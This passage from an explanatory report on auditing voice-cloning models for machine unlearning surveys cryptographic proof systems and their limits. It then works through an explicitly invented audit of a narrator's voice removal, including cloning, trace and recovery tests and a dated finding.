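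Cryptographic proofs let an outsider check a computation without repeating it or seeing the private data. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which the developer first publishes a hash of the training data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The developer then proves that it trained the model on that data. After a deletion request, it must prove that it updated the model by the agreed method and that the deleted record is no longer in the dataset. It must also provide proofs for every later update, because otherwise it could put the record back.

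The system identifies each record by a unique label. If the developer adds the same recording again under a new label, perhaps through a fake user account, the proof won't reveal it. It also won't reveal other recordings of the person that the developer missed, so someone still has to search the remaining data for the voice.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that earlier systems, whether they used cryptographic proofs or secure hardware, did not prevent developers from choosing convenient batches. They instead select each batch with random numbers that anyone can verify. With 1,024 records and batches of ten, a developer who can choose freely has about $3\times10^{23}$ possible batches, while one bound by verifiable random selection gets only 103 in each pass through the data. The system also flags retained records whose effect on the model is very close to that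 of the deleted one. The researchers leave open what to do about those records, since removing them could be unfair to the people who supplied them.

The main obstacle for speech models is the time needed to compute a proof. On an ordinary computer, proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds for a network with only four hidden neurons. At that speed, proving a run as long as Kim and colleagues' 145,000-step fine-tuning would take about 38 hours even for this tiny network, and a real speech model has many millions of weights.

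Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation needed in *ZK-APEX* by avoiding training during unlearning. Their method sets selected weights to zero and adjusts others by a fixed formula. Proving this calculation took about two hours for an image classifier and produced a 400-megabyte proof. They also tested the unlearning method on a language model with 125 million weights. The proof confirms that someone did the calculation correctly, but separate tests are needed to show whether the model forgot anything. This approach wouldn't suit TGU, which needs thousands of training steps.

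As of late 2026, no published study has used cryptographic proofs or a planted-data check to verify that a speech model has unlearned a person. For now, an auditor of a cloning model will mostly have to combine tests, logs and supervised retraining.

### Copies that the test doesn't reach

A developer could give the auditor one model and its customers another, deliberately or because some servers still run an old version. Zhang and colleagues assume that an auditor can match the model in use to the one in the proof, and Zhou and colleagues don't address the problem. To check for this, an auditor can record the hash of the files tested, then send the same prompts, texts and random seeds through ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't connect with the audit. If customers get the same model, the speech should match what the tested files produce, apart from small differences caused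 by running the model on different computers.

Giving each version of the model its own watermark can help the auditor tell which version produced a clip and catch an honest mix-up. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) describes AudioSeal, whose marks can identify, with almost perfect accuracy, which of 1,000 models produced a clip. A dishonest developer could still add the new version's mark to the old version's speech.

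Saved voice profiles need a separate search. The auditor can ask the developer to compare the person's speaker embedding with every stored profile, because a customer may have saved the voice under another name. Backups may contain the original model as well as the recordings and profiles, so restoring one could undo the removal. The developer should say when it will overwrite each backup, and keep a list of removals to repeat if it restores one before then.

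Other models may also descend from the original. Customers may have fine-tuned it, engineers may have compressed it for phones, or another team may have trained a new model on speech it generated. Maheri and colleagues designed their proofs for a situation like this, where a company sends a model to many devices, each device adapts it to its user, and some users ignore or fake a deletion request. An auditor can ask for a list of these models but can't be sure it is complete. Once a developer has published weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so any finding about a newer version should mention that the old one is still in circulation.

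### An invented audit

This audit is invented, including the people, company and figures. Joan Pell, an audiobook narrator, learns that Tarn Audio fine-tuned its cloning model, Tarn 2.3, on three hours of her recordings. She asks the company to remove the recordings' influence from the model and stop it from imitating her. Tarn runs the model on its own servers and also licenses the weights to four audiobook studios, which fine-tune it on their own narrators.

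Tarn repeats the fine-tuning without Pell's recordings, with the training data in a random order drawn by the auditor. It then uses TGU to suppress her voice, with 15 minutes of new speech that she supplies. The result is Tarn 2.4. Tarn gives the auditor both versions, the model saved between the two stages, and its training records.

Before receiving any of these files, the auditor writes down the tests and the pass marks and sends a dated copy to Pell and Tarn. The auditor will judge each claim on its own tests, so a good result on one can't make up for a failure on another. The auditor will report that the voice is suppressed for studios only if Tarn 2.4 passes both the cloning test and the recovery test.

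For the cloning test, the auditor first tries 12 combinations of prompt length, background noise and guidance strength. Clean ten-second prompts with guidance off give the highest similarity scores. The auditor then generates 1,000 outputs under those conditions, two from each of 500 new clips, and each clip comes from a different audiobook chapter. Three verifiers flag 22 outputs, but listeners who know Pell's voice hear her in none of them. The same process catches 90% of the original model's clones. If results from the same clip have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 outputs are worth about 833 independent trials, so the highest clone rate not ruled out is

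$$\frac{1-0.05^{1/833}}{0.9}\approx 0.4\%$$

The trace test uses the model saved between the two stages, because suppression changes how the model responds to Pell's prompts. The auditor fine-tunes 20 comparison models without her original recordings and 20 with them, then prompts each to recite other recordings of hers. Speaker similarity averages 0.612 without the original recordings and 0.655 with them, with a standard deviation of 0.010 in both groups. A new model trained without them should score between 0.591 and 0.633 about 95% of the time. The auditor also repeats Tarn's suppression stage from the log and reproduces Tarn 2.4 except for rounding errors.

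For the recovery test, the auditor fine-tunes Tarn 2.4 on 20 other narrators, as a studio would. The auditor does this five times and tests 200 outputs from Pell's prompts after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps of each run.

| Test | Rule fixed in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Pass if the clone rate is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, word error rate is below 5%, and retained speakers' similarity falls by no more than 0.05 | No clones, so the rate is below 0.4%; word error rate 2.8%; similarity fell by 0.02 | Pass |
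| Trace | Pass if the retrained model scores within the 95% range and Tarn 2.3 scores outside it | Range 0.591 to 0.633; retrained model 0.618; Tarn 2.3 0.661 | Pass |
| Recovery | Fail if listeners confirm five or more clones among 200 outputs at any point | Between 27 and 52 clones in each run after 2,000 steps | Fail |

After 500 steps, no run had produced more than two clones. If Tarn had been free to choose the stopping point after seeing the results, it could have reported a pass.

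The auditor's finding reads:

> This finding applies to Tarn 2.4, file hash 7c41e9d2, tested from 5 to 23 October 2026. The auditor tested an attacker who has the unmodified model, knows the removal method and holds public recordings of Joan Pell. Of the 12 conditions tried, suppression was weakest with clean ten-second prompts and guidance off, and 1,000 attempts under that condition produced no clone of her voice. The clone rate there is below 0.4% with 95% confidence, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between outputs from the same clip. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker making 100 attempts would have a 33% chance of at least one clone. One speaker-level test found no trace of the recordings Tarn used before the request, but it would miss between 1% and 2% of models trained on all of those recordings, and more if the trace were weaker. Tarn 2.4 was, however, trained on 15 minutes of speech that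 Ms Pell supplied for suppression. The suppression does not survive fine-tuning: after 2,000 steps on other narrators' speech, 19% of outputs prompted with Ms Pell's speech were in her voice. The auditor therefore does not support a claim of suppression for studios that can fine-tune the model. Two of the four studios have not confirmed that they deleted Tarn 2.3, which can still clone her voice, and Tarn will overwrite its last backup of that version on 14 January 2027. This finding expires on 23 April 2027, or earlier if Tarn changes the model, its filters or its default settings, including to remove another voice.

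Tarn's publicity department would prefer to announce that "independent tests confirm we have permanently erased Joan Pell's voice from our AI". "Permanently" is wrong because Tarn 2.4 failed the recovery test. "Erased" doesn't distinguish between finding no trace of her old recordings and training the model not to imitate her, which required new recordings. "Our AI" includes the copies of Tarn 2.3 that two studios may still be using. Tarn could keep Tarn 2.4 on its own servers, where customers can't fine-tune it, and withhold the weights from studios until a later version passes the recovery test.
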